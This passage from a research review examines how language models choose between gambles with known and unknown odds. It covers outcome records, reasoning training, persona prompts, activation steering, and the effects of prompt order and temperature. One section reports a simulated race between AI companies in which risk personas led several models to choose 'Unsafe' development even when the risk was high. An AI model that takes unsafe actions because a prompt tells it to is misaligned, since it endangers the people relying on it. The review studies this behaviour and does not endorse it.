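Ten answers per prompt is also a small sample. If a model gives the same answer all ten times, its true rate of giving that answer could still be as low as about 69 percent (95 percent confidence interval). The results changed little when the researchers took 50 answers, and the split between the two groups remained when they simulated new answers from the observed rates (p < 0.001). That simulation reused the same three pairs, so it doesn't show that the groups would differ as clearly on other gambles.

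### Choosing from a record of outcomes

Psychologists have long known that people choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience than when they read a description of it. The researchers adapted this comparison for models by showing each one a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option, drawn at random from the same gambles. They call the resulting change in choices the description–history gap.

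A record of past outcomes gives only an estimate of the odds. If an option has paid out 15 times in 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true chance of paying runs from 51 to 91 percent. With 75 payouts in 100, it runs from 65 to 83 percent. Choosing from a record therefore lies between risk, where the odds are known, and Ellsberg's unknown urn, about which the chooser has no data.

All seven commercial models moved away from the maximiser and towards the human sample when they saw records of past outcomes. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved little and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, while the conversational models changed a great deal. The researchers plot these shifts without giving figures, but we can roughly judge their size from the fitted values of β, which measures how strongly a chooser responds to differences in utility. The researchers limited β to a range from 0.01, where choice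 is practically random, to 1,000.

| Chooser | Stated odds, β for gains / losses | Records, β for gains / losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1000 / 802 | 460 / 1000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 / 711 | 1000 / 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 / 857 | 147 / 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 / 244 | 4.81 / 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 / 149 | 11 / 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 / 42 | 2.61 / 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 39 |
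| Human sample | 96 / 0.01 | 7 / 7 |

β stayed at 100 or above in every reasoning model, while β for gains fell at least tenfold in every conversational model. The individual values are imprecise. For instance, the confidence interval for the human β for gains runs from 7 to 379 with stated odds. GPT-4.1 went from consistent choices about gains and random ones about losses to the reverse, which looks more like an unstable fit or an unstable model than a change of attitude.

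People's choices, by contrast, became more like the maximiser's when they saw records, and their fitted exponent rose from 0.87 to 0.98. This complicates the finding that models became more human-like, because a reasoning model whose choices stay the same will then correlate better with people's. The researchers think this probably explains the rise in correlation for reasoning models.

Nearly all the open models, including the reasoning models, chose much less like the maximiser when they saw records of past outcomes. The paper's summary that reasoning models behave similarly in both conditions therefore describes GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 much better than it does the open reasoning models. In slides on *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge warns that a benchmark with only explicit probabilities may overstate how rational a model is.

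The meaning of "maximising" is less clear when the odds are uncertain. In the first pair, option A has the higher expected value as a gain, but it would have the lower average in nearly half of all possible records. The researchers do not specify whether their maximiser uses the true odds or the averages in the records. It probably uses the averages, because GPT-5.1 could not have followed the true odds so closely from the information it had. If so, a high correlation means that a model treats the recorded frequencies as if they were the odds, as someone with a single best estimate would.

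The gap might also reflect difficulty with arithmetic more than uncertainty, because a conversational model that answers with a single letter has to average up to 200 numbers without writing anything down. The researchers rule out the possibility that the records are too long for the models to process, since they take up only a small part of the text the models can handle. They also found that the commercial conversational models were closer to the maximiser with 100 outcomes than with 20, whereas difficulty with long lists should have moved them further away. Giving the model a tally, such as "15 payouts of 100 in 20 rounds", would remove the arithmetic and leave the odds just as uncertain.

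Even if uncertainty causes the gap, the gap would not show whether a model is ambiguity averse. In the first and third pairs, both options come with records of equal length, so neither offers known odds. In the second pair, one option's record shows the same 3,500 every time. A model that prefers that option when the amounts are gains could dislike risk, ambiguity or both.

A better test would state the odds of one option and give a record of past outcomes for the other. For example, a model could choose between a stated 50 percent chance of a prize and an option that has paid the same prize 10 times in 20. If the model starts by treating every possible chance of a payout as equally likely, that record and a record of 50 payouts in 100 both imply a 50 percent chance. An ambiguity-averse model should need a larger premium to accept the option with the shorter record.

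### What the open models suggest about training

The commercial models differ in too many ways to show why the two groups behave differently. The researchers therefore compared conversational and reasoning versions of three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. Each reasoning version was much closer to the maximiser than its conversational counterpart when the odds were stated.

It was also more predictable. With stated odds, the correlation between a model's choices and the fitted formula's predictions rose from 0.64 to 1.00 for Qwen2.5, from 0.57 to 0.99 for Qwen3 and from 0.73 to 1.00 for Olmo. With records of past outcomes, it rose from 0.50 to 0.94 for Qwen3 and from 0.44 to 1.00 for Olmo, but only from 0.46 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5.

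The researchers conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups. The comparison supports this, but a reasoning version usually also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the pairs differ in two ways. If the 1,024-token limit on each answer included that reasoning, it could have cut off some long chains of thought before the model gave a choice. The researchers dropped answers without a valid choice, so the remaining trials would then be mainly those in which the model reasoned briefly.

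Olmo's post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The table shows the correlation between the fitted formula's predictions and the choices of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints after each stage.

| Stage completed | Instruct, stated odds | Think, stated odds | Instruct, records | Think, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
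| DPO | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

With stated odds, the Think and Instruct models already differed after supervised fine-tuning. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed little, and the researchers report no systematic effect of either. This is more direct evidence about preference training than a comparison between successive commercial releases. It does not support the claim that preference training makes choices between gambles more human-like, but it covers only one model family and one set of preference data. DPO may have affected the 7B Think model's choices from records of past outcomes, where the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.96, although the 32B Think model had already reached 0.95 before DPO.

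The order of Olmo's training complicates the conclusion about mathematical reasoning. The Allen Institute began the Instruct model's supervised fine-tuning from the Think model's fine-tuned checkpoint, so the Instruct model had already learned from examples of reasoning, but it still behaved like a conversational model. The later examples of direct answers may have undone the effect of the reasoning examples. Or the Think model may follow expected value because it works out the answer before choosing, and the Instruct model might also follow it if it wrote out the calculation first.

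### Training to reason, reasoning first, and explaining the choice

"Reasoning" can mean training that changes a model's weights, a chain of thought the model writes before it answers, or a justification the user asks for. These can have different effects, and studies often vary more than one at a time.

The experiment with the three pairs varied the justification that models had to give. One prompt asked for only the letter of the chosen option, another for the letter and one brief sentence of explanation, and a third for the letter and a brief mathematical explanation. Most conversational models were closest to the maximiser when they had to give one sentence. Asking for mathematics often led to worse choices than asking for a sentence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was closest to the maximiser when it gave no explanation.

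Four of the seven reasoning models barely reacted to these requests: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted as the conversational models did. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think gave the same answers with and without a sentence of explanation, but their answers changed when they had to give a mathematical explanation.

The researchers suggest that asking conversational models for mathematics makes them wordier but not more rational. The wording of the prompts may also matter, because the prompts asked for the choice "plus" an explanation. This could lead a model to choose before explaining, so that the explanation cannot affect the choice. The researchers acknowledge that they did not distinguish between explanations given before the choice and those given after it.

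Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing between assets. All four became more biased towards an option's position. In Llama 3.1 8B the bias estimate rose from 0.172 to 2.628, and in Qwen3 8B it changed direction, from 0.305 to −1.141. Choices generally became more deterministic, but the effect on risk aversion was mixed. Unlike the reasoning models, the small models were therefore still sensitive to the order of the options when prompted to reason.

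Thinking mode helped more clearly in *Sparks of Rationality*, where it made the Qwen3 models' choices depend much more on expected value. The distilled reasoning model that Wang, Li and Chen tested also fits this pattern, since its choices were hard to predict when it could do almost no reasoning.

Newer models may need written reasoning less, at least for simple gambles. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models with their built-in reasoning switched off. Each model chose between a 50 percent chance of 20 game tokens and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. Some prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, and others asked for the answer alone. Early models were closer to risk neutrality when they reasoned first.

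The full-size models became more neutral over time. Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the sure amount they treated as equal to the gamble was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 followed expected value closely even though half of its prompts left no room for calculation. Training for reasoning could explain this, but so could larger scale or any other change between releases. The calculation is also easy, since it only requires halving 20.

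Not all recent reasoning models behave like the maximiser. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, at its default reasoning setting, valued the same gamble at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a person.

The sure amounts rose in steps of one token, so the estimate of 9.49 means that GPT-5.6 gambled when the sure amount was 9 tokens and took the sure amount when it was 10. At 10 tokens the two options have the same expected value, so a model that maximises expected value could choose either, and GPT-5.6 chose the sure amount. This choice involved risk rather than ambiguity, but similar tie-breaking could explain why models nearly always take the known urn.

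## Persona prompts and other ways of setting a risk attitude

On the questionnaire that Wang, Li and Chen used, an aggressive persona raised a model's risk tolerance far more than preference training on risk-seeking choices did. Prompts can clearly change a model's answers about risk, but it is unclear whether a persona brings out a disposition the model already has, replaces it with another, or just indicates which answer the user wants.

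A model that has taken on a new attitude to risk should still respond to the odds, since even someone who loves risk prefers a good gamble to a bad one. If it is only giving the answer that seems to be expected, it may take the risky option whatever it pays. The experiments below contain signs of this second behaviour and little evidence that personas reveal a disposition. None of them offers the same prize at known and at unknown odds, so they can't show how a persona affects a model's attitude to ambiguity.

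### Demographic and personality descriptions

An early study, *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia et al., 2024), had models choose between lotteries in the role of people with particular demographic characteristics. Claude 3 Opus became more risk-averse when the person described had a physical disability or belonged to a sexual minority. The change shows what the model associates with such people, which may or may not be accurate.

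Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, instead prompted GPT-4o to express different levels of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They asked it what guaranteed amount would be as good as each of several gambles, and fitted prospect theory's formula to its answers. A risk-neutral chooser would name $90 for a 90 percent chance of $100. GPT-4o was close to risk-neutral without a persona, but personality prompts could make it either risk-averse or risk-seeking. Openness had the largest effect.

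Openness also predicts risk-taking in people, and Hartley and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o generalises the link between personality and risk much as humans do. The wording of the prompts might also explain the result, because the personality inventory in the study counts adventurousness as one facet of Openness, so describing a very open person may come close to describing someone who takes risks. GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, was less consistent. Its risk attitude changed steadily when the prompt strengthened or weakened one adjective, but not across pairs of opposite adjectives.

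### Six levels of risk persona in a race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested risk personas in a simulated race between two AI companies. In each round, both companies choose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Choosing Unsafe moves a company 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earns it 1.4 more points that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company in the lead at the end wins 100 points, or the two split the prize if they are level. But a winner can lose everything it has earned, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

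Suppose both companies make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race. If they choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If they choose Unsafe, each earns 68 points when nothing goes wrong. The expected value of choosing Unsafe is therefore 61.2 points at a maximum risk of 10 percent and 6.8 points at 90 percent.

The prompt could include one of six risk personas, adapted from a scale on which people choose among gambles. Between the lowest and highest persona levels, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50.5 percentage points in GPT-5-nano, 61.3 in Claude Sonnet 5, 81.6 in Claude Opus 5 and 98.3 in GPT-5.6 Terra. The increases in three other models fell within this range.

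These personas seem to have outweighed the risk level in some models' choices. Without a persona, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. A rise of 81.6 points means that it chose Unsafe at least 81.6 percent of the time at the highest persona level. Unless most of the races in the sample were low-risk, it must often have chosen Unsafe in high-risk races too.

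The change could also be abrupt. The table shows the percentage of the time two models chose Unsafe in races with more than two companies. The figures combine the rates Pham and colleagues report for leaders, trailers and companies in between.

| Model | No persona | Levels 1–2 | Levels 3–4 | Levels 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 25 | 7 | 38 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84 | 3 | 95 | 99 |

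GPT-5-nano's choices changed gradually from one level to the next. Between the second and third levels, GPT-5.4-nano went from almost never choosing Unsafe to nearly always choosing it, although the third level is supposed to describe a moderate attitude.

The option names may have contributed to the personas' effect, since a model could match a cautious persona to "Safe" and a bold one to "Unsafe" without considering the payoffs. The researchers replaced these names with the letters P and Q in a separate test of how the game's presentation affects play. Using the letters with the risk personas would help show how much of the effect comes from matching words.

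Before playing the same game, 341 human participants chose among gambles for real stakes. Their choices were almost uncorrelated with how often they chose Unsafe in the game (r = −0.015, p = 0.79, 95 percent confidence interval roughly −0.12 to 0.09). On average, participants chose Unsafe between 49 and 62 percent of the time, whichever gamble they had picked.

The human figure measures a disposition that participants were not told to act on, while the persona is an instruction about how to act. The contrast therefore does not mean that models have stronger risk preferences than people. Pham and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and interpret the persona as an instruction, not as evidence of a stable preference. A closer human equivalent of the persona prompt would be to ask people to play the race as a daring or a cautious executive. A closer model equivalent of the human measure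 would be to record models' choices among gambles without a persona and see whether those choices predict how they play.

### Risk personas when the odds are unknown

The rules of the race state how likely a winner is to lose everything. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, tested personas in a foraging game in which the model is not told the odds. In each of 120 rounds, Llama 3.3 70B chose one of nine locations. Location 1 was worth 1 point, location 2 was worth 4, and so on up to 81 points for location 9. Locations with higher rewards were closer to a predator, and the model lost 10 points if it was attacked. It had to learn the chance of an attack from a record of its earlier rounds.

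The researchers tried eight persona texts, with 50 simulated agents for each, and fitted this formula to the agents' choices:

value of a location = P(no attack) × reward^θ − P(attack) × 10^θ.

An agent with θ = 1 maximises expected value, and a lower θ means more caution. The table paraphrases the eight texts.

| Persona text | Fitted θ |
|---|---|
| Thinks avoiding risk is wise and intends to take the safe, sure option | 0.00 |
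| Sees risk-taking as unwise and leans towards the safer option | 0.00 |
| Thinks the highest average payoff is best and weighs gain and loss evenly | 0.33 |
| Takes the bolder option only when it pays on balance | 0.57 |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Sees risk-taking as worthwhile and leans towards the bolder option | 1.40 |
| Thinks moderate risks are worthwhile and leans towards the bolder option | 1.43 |
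| Is confident about risk and goes for the bold, high-reward option | 1.46 |

For comparison, θ was 0.65 for Llama without a persona and 0.74 for 764 people who played the same game.

The texts had effects in roughly the intended order, but some effects were much stronger than the wording suggests. The second text only tells the model to lean towards safety, yet all 50 agents stayed at location 1 in every round, as they did with the firmer first text.

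The third text is the closest to an instruction to maximise expected value, but it made Llama more cautious than it was without a persona. In the second half of the game, agents with this text earned 7.70 points per round, against 11.62 for agents without a persona and 14.68 for those with the risk-loving persona in the sixth row. Okada and colleagues eventually used the text as their risk-averse persona. Perhaps the model treated the advice to weigh gain and loss evenly as an instruction to be moderate. It also had to answer at once, without first working out the average payoffs in writing. Telling a model to value the highest average payoff may therefore help little, or even make its choices worse, if it cannot calculate before answering.

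Because the model starts without knowing the odds, the game involves ambiguity as well as risk, and the fitted θ can't separate them. Suppose an agent has learned that location 3, worth 9 points, has a 20 percent chance of an attack, but has little experience of location 6, worth 36. If the chance of an attack at location 6 is 50 percent, its expected value is 13 points, compared with 5.2 for location 3. An agent with θ = 0.33 would still choose location 3. So would an agent with θ = 1 that considers any chance of attack between 30 and 70 percent possible and plans for the worst, because at 70 percent the expected value of location 6 is only 3.8 points.

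The second agent is neutral towards risk and averse to ambiguity. But the formula gives every agent the same starting beliefs and has no term for ambiguity attitude, so it would probably fit a low θ to both agents. The cautious personas could have made Llama give more weight to losses, predict more attacks or avoid locations it had little information about.

### Does a risk persona leave other choices alone?

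A persona meant to set only a risk attitude should leave unrelated choices unchanged. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* by asking models two kinds of question under the same persona. Some questions concerned the attribute the persona described, such as whether to take on a region with stable sales or one with variable sales. Others were unrelated to it, such as whether to use a tangerine or a pewter phone case.

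The researchers then switched the persona between liking and disliking risk, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. For example, if a model picks tangerine 70 percent of the time as a risk-lover and 45 percent as a risk-avoider, the shift is 0.25. They counted any shift above 0.15 on the unrelated question as a failure. Other test cases used personas about patience and choices about sound.

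Each unrelated question appeared with three versions of the persona. One did not mention colour, one stated a preference for vivid or muted colours, and one said that the user had no consistent leaning. Across 477 test cases and five open models, stating a colour preference reduced the failure rate to between 0 and 3.6 percent, while stating that the user had no consistent leaning left it between 37.7 and 76.3 percent, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. The personas with the neutral wording kept their full effect on the choices they were meant to change, so the models were not ignoring them.

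The models might associate vivid colours with boldness, but this could explain only some of the failures. When choosing between red and blue of equal intensity, OLMo-2-32B and Qwen3-32B rarely failed, but Gemma-2-27B and Qwen3.5-9B still failed on more than four fifths of the questions. Personas about patience also affected choices between horizontal and vertical layouts.

These side effects can distort the measured effect of a risk persona. In one experiment, five models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompt said that the person had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, switching from the risk-averse to the risk-loving persona raised the probability of choosing that fund by 95.0 percentage points. When the stable fund had the vivid brochure, the rise was 69.5 points. Three models accounted for this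 25.5-point difference, and the other two showed almost none. Asking the models about their instructions would not have exposed the problem, because Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B correctly reported the neutral colour preference at least 97 percent of the time, but the colours still affected their choices.

The researchers traced most of the unwanted influence to the model's attention to the persona's risk description while it compares the options. Blocking that attention reduced the unrelated shifts by 72 to 88 percent. However, the model also uses this attention to apply the persona to risk choices. Blocking it in a fifth of the attention heads (the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier text) lowered the average unrelated shift from 0.328 to 0.096 but left only 52 percent of the intended effect.

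Ren and colleagues did not test attitudes to unknown odds. But these are much more closely related to risk than phone case colour is, so a risk persona could easily change them too. Adding to the prompt that the person does not mind whether the odds are known might not prevent this, since stating neutrality often failed for colour.

### What a model reports and what it chooses

If a persona or another intervention gave a model a general attitude to risk, its self-reports and its choices should change together. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this with activation steering on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour by having the models decide how many cards to turn over or how many times to pump up a balloon, where going further brings more reward but a higher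 risk of loss. They measured self-reports with a Big Five questionnaire and a scale of willingness to take part in risky activities.

The researchers built the steering directions from several kinds of material and compared each direction's effect with that of random directions. The table shows in how many combinations of method, model and measure the effect clearly exceeded that of random directions.

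| Source of the direction | Clear effect on behaviour | Clear effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices in a task | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |

Steering a model with a description of a thrill-seeker made it describe itself as a risk-taker but did not make it take more risks. The directions built from choices did change behaviour, but a direction taken from one task kept only 7 percent of its effect when used on the other. These directions seem to reflect how to play a particular game more than a general taste for risk.

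Task instructions were the only source that affected both the models' reported willingness to take risks and their behaviour, and much of the effect on behaviour came from superficial cues. One instruction told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", which concerns quantity as well as risk. After the researchers removed components related to quantities, wording and answer format, 32 percent of the behavioural effect remained. They also combined two directions to make a model report more willingness to take risks while taking fewer, or the reverse, and this produced opposite changes in 77 percent of cases.

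Persona prompts had strong effects in the race and the foraging game, which seems to conflict with the 0 of 40 for trait descriptions. Okada and colleagues also tried simple trait labels, such as a moderately risk-tolerant person, in a pilot with ten agents per level. These labels moved θ from 0 to about 1.35, the same range as their longer texts, while Big Five descriptions moved it only from 0.07 to 0.92. Trait descriptions in a prompt can therefore change choices, at least in a 70-billion-parameter model.

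Using a prompt instead of steering may not fully explain the difference, since Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar ordering of methods with prompts. Their models were also much smaller and their tasks were different. In practice, a questionnaire is a poor way to check whether a persona has worked, so the choices themselves need testing, preferably in more than one task.

### Steering risk attitudes without a persona

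Activation steering has an advantage over a persona for studying attitudes, because the prompt contains no description from which the model could infer the desired answer. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) built a steering vector from the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model made 3,000 choices between gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100 with stated probabilities. After each choice, the chosen gamble stayed and a new one replaced the other, so the gambles the model favoured appeared more often. The paper estimated how much the model liked each gamble from these frequencies, then fitted a regression that predicted the estimates from the model's internal activations. The regression weights became the steering vector.

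Adding this vector made the model choose the riskier option more often, and subtracting it made the model choose that option less often. The test gambles included an 80 percent chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and a 5 percent chance of $100 against a sure $5. A vector built from lists of words about risk and safety had little effect on these choices. This agrees with Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that a model's own choices are a better source than descriptions for steering its behaviour.

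The vector built from choices also changed how the model described 150 real activities and how risky it rated them. When steered towards risk-seeking, the model described stealing a cable connection as slightly less serious than some other kinds of theft. Zhu and colleagues present this transfer as a success, but it makes the effect of steering on choices harder to interpret. If steering makes dangers look smaller, the model may take more risks because its beliefs have changed, not because it has become more tolerant of risk. Stating the odds in the prompt limits how far beliefs can matter, but when the odds are unknown, a more optimistic estimate and a greater tolerance for ambiguity could produce the same choice.

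The spillover may be partly avoidable, because different vectors had the strongest effects on choices and on ratings. The researchers computed a separate vector for each layer of the network, and the layer 39 vector worked best on choices and the layer 8 vector on ratings.

It is hard to say whether steering gives better control than a persona. Zhu and colleagues compared their vector with two other vectors, not with a persona prompt. Steering strength can vary continuously, whereas small changes in a persona sometimes had large effects, as in GPT-5.4-nano. But steering requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models, and very strong steering can degrade a model's answers, as the emotion experiments in *Sparks of Rationality* showed. A fair comparison would use a persona and a vector that have the same effect on gambles with stated odds, then measure how much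 each changes unrelated choices.

### Separating risk from ambiguity in a persona

Two earlier results are the closest evidence on how a persona affects choices between known and unknown odds, though neither used a persona with a stated attitude to risk. Qwen3-4B still chose the known urn nearly every time when prompted to be sad. Bini and colleagues' rational-investor instruction slightly increased rational answers across six questions, only one of which involved ambiguity.

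Giving a model a risk persona and then the urn problem would not be enough to show whether changing its risk attitude also changes its ambiguity attitude, because words that describe caution often apply to both kinds of uncertainty. A model told that it "dislikes uncertainty" might avoid both gambles with stated odds and urns with unknown contents just by following that description.

Existing materials for setting a risk attitude contain many words about certainty and uncertainty. To represent risk and safety, Zhu and colleagues used word lists that grouped "uncertainty" and "unpredictability" with "gamble", and "certainty" and "predictability" with "safety". The most cautious text in the foraging experiment includes an instruction to take the "safe, sure option". In the urn problem, neither urn guarantees a prize, but the one with known contents sounds surer, so a loose match between the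 persona's wording and the urns' descriptions could determine the model's choice.

A persona can avoid this overlap by describing a choice instead of a feeling. For risk, it could say that the person would rather have a sure $30 than toss a coin for $100. For ambiguity, it could say that the person is happy to bet on a coin toss but would want a larger prize to bet on a game whose odds they don't know. A researcher would then test the model's risk attitude by asking what sure amount is as good as a known even chance of $100, and its ambiguity attitude by asking what known chance is as good as a bet on each colour from the unknown urn. The table shows how three personas might answer if each affected only the attitude it describes.

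| Persona | Sure amount for an even chance of $100 | Matching probability for red | Matching probability for black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral and ambiguity-neutral | $50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk-averse only | $25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ambiguity-averse only | $50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The second persona has the same matching probabilities as the first because risk attitude does not affect them. If the risk-averse persona also lowered a model's matching probabilities to 0.40, it would have changed the model's ambiguity attitude along with its risk attitude. If it instead lowered the matching probability for red and raised the one for black by the same amount, it would have changed only the model's belief about the urn's contents.

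## Whether measured attitudes survive changes of prompt, task and temperature

Several studies of gambles and investments with stated odds suggest that a language model's choices can be almost perfectly consistent within one prompt format and still imply a different attitude to risk when the same options appear in another. There is much less evidence about unknown odds, because the main experiments that gave models urn gambles at different temperatures did not measure attitudes to ambiguity.

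### What should stay the same

A chooser with a stable ambiguity attitude can still give different answers to different prompts. The table shows how such a chooser should respond to changes in the two-urn question when the known urn is 50–50 and both urns pay the same prize.

| Change | Expected response | What another response would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the urns | Same urn | A habit of taking one position |
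| Swap the labels A and B | Same urn | A preference for one letter |
| Reword the question | Same urn | A reaction to particular words |
| Make black the winning colour | Same urn, if both colours seem equally likely | A belief that one colour is more common |
| Multiply both prizes by ten | Same urn | A reaction to the size of the numbers |
| Raise the sampling temperature | Same urn favoured, but less consistently | A change in more than random noise |

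Changing the temperature should change the choose-known rate without changing which urn the model favours. Suppose the score for the known urn's label is 1 higher than the score for the other label. The model then picks the known urn every time at a temperature of 0, 88 percent of the time at 0.5, 73 percent at 1 and 66 percent at 1.5. Two studies run at different temperatures could therefore report very different rates for the same preference.

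Order effects can hide a preference. A model that always takes the first option picks the known urn in half of the trials when the order is randomised, so it looks neutral, as Olmo3-7B Instruct did at first. A model that prefers known odds can also look neutral. If the known urn's label gets 1 extra logit point and whichever option comes first gets 4, the model picks the known urn 99 percent of the time when it comes first and 5 percent when it comes second. Overall, it picks the known urn 52 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent without the order effect.

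### Reading preferences from next-token scores

Researchers can measure such effects directly from the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens. Buchanan and Foster treat these scores as the values in a random utility model, a standard tool in economics. In such a model, a person attaches a value to each option, a random disturbance raises or lowers each value, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those that a language model uses to sample tokens. Sampling at temperature τ is equivalent to adding a separate Gumbel disturbance, multiplied by τ, to each score and taking the token with the highest total.

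Economists have to infer the values people place on options from their choices, but they can read an open model's scores directly. For commercial models, Buchanan and Foster sampled repeated answers and estimated the values from them, as economists do with people. The equivalence between scores and values holds for any set of scores, including scores that depend on which option comes first, so it makes any preferences a model has easy to measure but does not show that the model has them.

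They therefore tested twelve models on pairs of investments described by expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. Every model always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. Preferences across separate pairs rarely formed a cycle. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest on this, with 86 percent of its chains of preferences consistent.

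The models did much worse when the two options were identical. An unbiased model would choose each letter half the time. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with an average split of about 58 to 42, while Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose one letter almost every time. This bias is harmless when the options are identical. But in Buchanan and Foster's own results it also appeared when the options differed, although they claim it doesn't. They showed seven open models each pair of investments in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, and so changed its choice of investment.

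| Type of pair | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One investment is better on both return and risk | 0 percent |
| One has a higher return, the other a lower risk | 14 percent |
| The two are equally good according to the fitted utility | 42 percent |

Position matters most when a model is close to indifferent, as it may well be between two urns with equal prizes. Even so, most models in *Sparks of Rationality* took the known urn nearly every time when the order was randomised. If position decided a choice, the model would take the unknown urn in one of the two orders, so a choose-known rate of 98 percent means that position decided at most 4 percent of such pairs. Those models had some real tendency towards the known urn, though it may only have broken ties.

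### Adding an option that nobody should want

Another test added a third investment that was worse than both of the others. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding it should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. All twelve models violated this to some degree. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.33 out of 1, which corresponds to a roughly fivefold change in the odds. If a model chose A over B by two to one, a change of that size could raise A's share of the choices between A and B from 67 to 91 percent or lower it to 29 percent. Llama 3.1 8B was the least affected, with a score of 0.92, or a change of about 17 percent in the odds.

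Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position explains both this failure and the uneven treatment of identical options. They report a strong correlation between the two scores, but it is only about 0.24 across the twelve models in their results. Gemma 2 treated identical options fairly evenly, but the third option strongly affected its choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed the opposite pattern.

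The score also depends on how far apart a model's scores for the options are. When the gap is large, the odds can change a lot while the model still makes the same choice nearly every time. The failure therefore matters for predicting choices mainly when the original options have similar scores.

### Thirty urn gambles at five temperatures

Jeff Helzner's experiments are the most detailed test of how temperature affects models' choices about gambles with unknown odds. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, he compared two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 30 urn gambles that paid between $0 and $3 depending on the colour drawn. The gambles fell into three tiers, and *From Insurance to Urns* gives these examples.

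| Ambiguity | Number of gambles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 40 red, 30 blue, 20 green and 10 white balls |
| Moderate | 12 | 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow, with at least 15 of each |
| High | 10 | 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow in an unknown mixture |

In the first example, red paid $3, green $2, blue $1 and white nothing, so the expected value was $1.90. The model wrote a short assessment of each gamble, then used these assessments to choose between two, three or four gambles. Each of the 100 problems appeared in three orders, which gave about 300 choices at each temperature. GPT-4o made its choices at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. Anthropic's interface does not allow temperatures above 1, so Claude's temperatures ran from 0 to 1.

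Helzner fitted the choices with a random-utility rule like the one Wang, Li and Chen used, extended to menus of up to four gambles:

probability of choosing a gamble = exp(s × its expected utility) / sum over available gambles of exp(s × expected utility).

The sensitivity s corresponds to their β, so a higher s means the choices follow expected utility more reliably. Utility runs from 0 for the worst payout to 1 for the best. When two gambles differ by 0.02 in expected utility (6 cents if utility is proportional to money), a chooser with s = 110 takes the better one 90 percent of the time, and one with s = 52 takes it 74 percent.

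Those two values are close to GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity at the lowest and highest temperatures, which was 110 at 0 and 52 at 1.5. The estimates in between, in order of rising temperature, were 107, 100 and 84. These are too uncertain to establish a fall at every step, but the overall decline is well supported. For comparison, both models also chose which of several insurance claims most needed investigation. The table shows the estimated change in sensitivity for each one-unit rise in temperature.

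| Model and task | Change in s | 90 percent credible interval | Probability of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o, insurance claims | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance claims | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |

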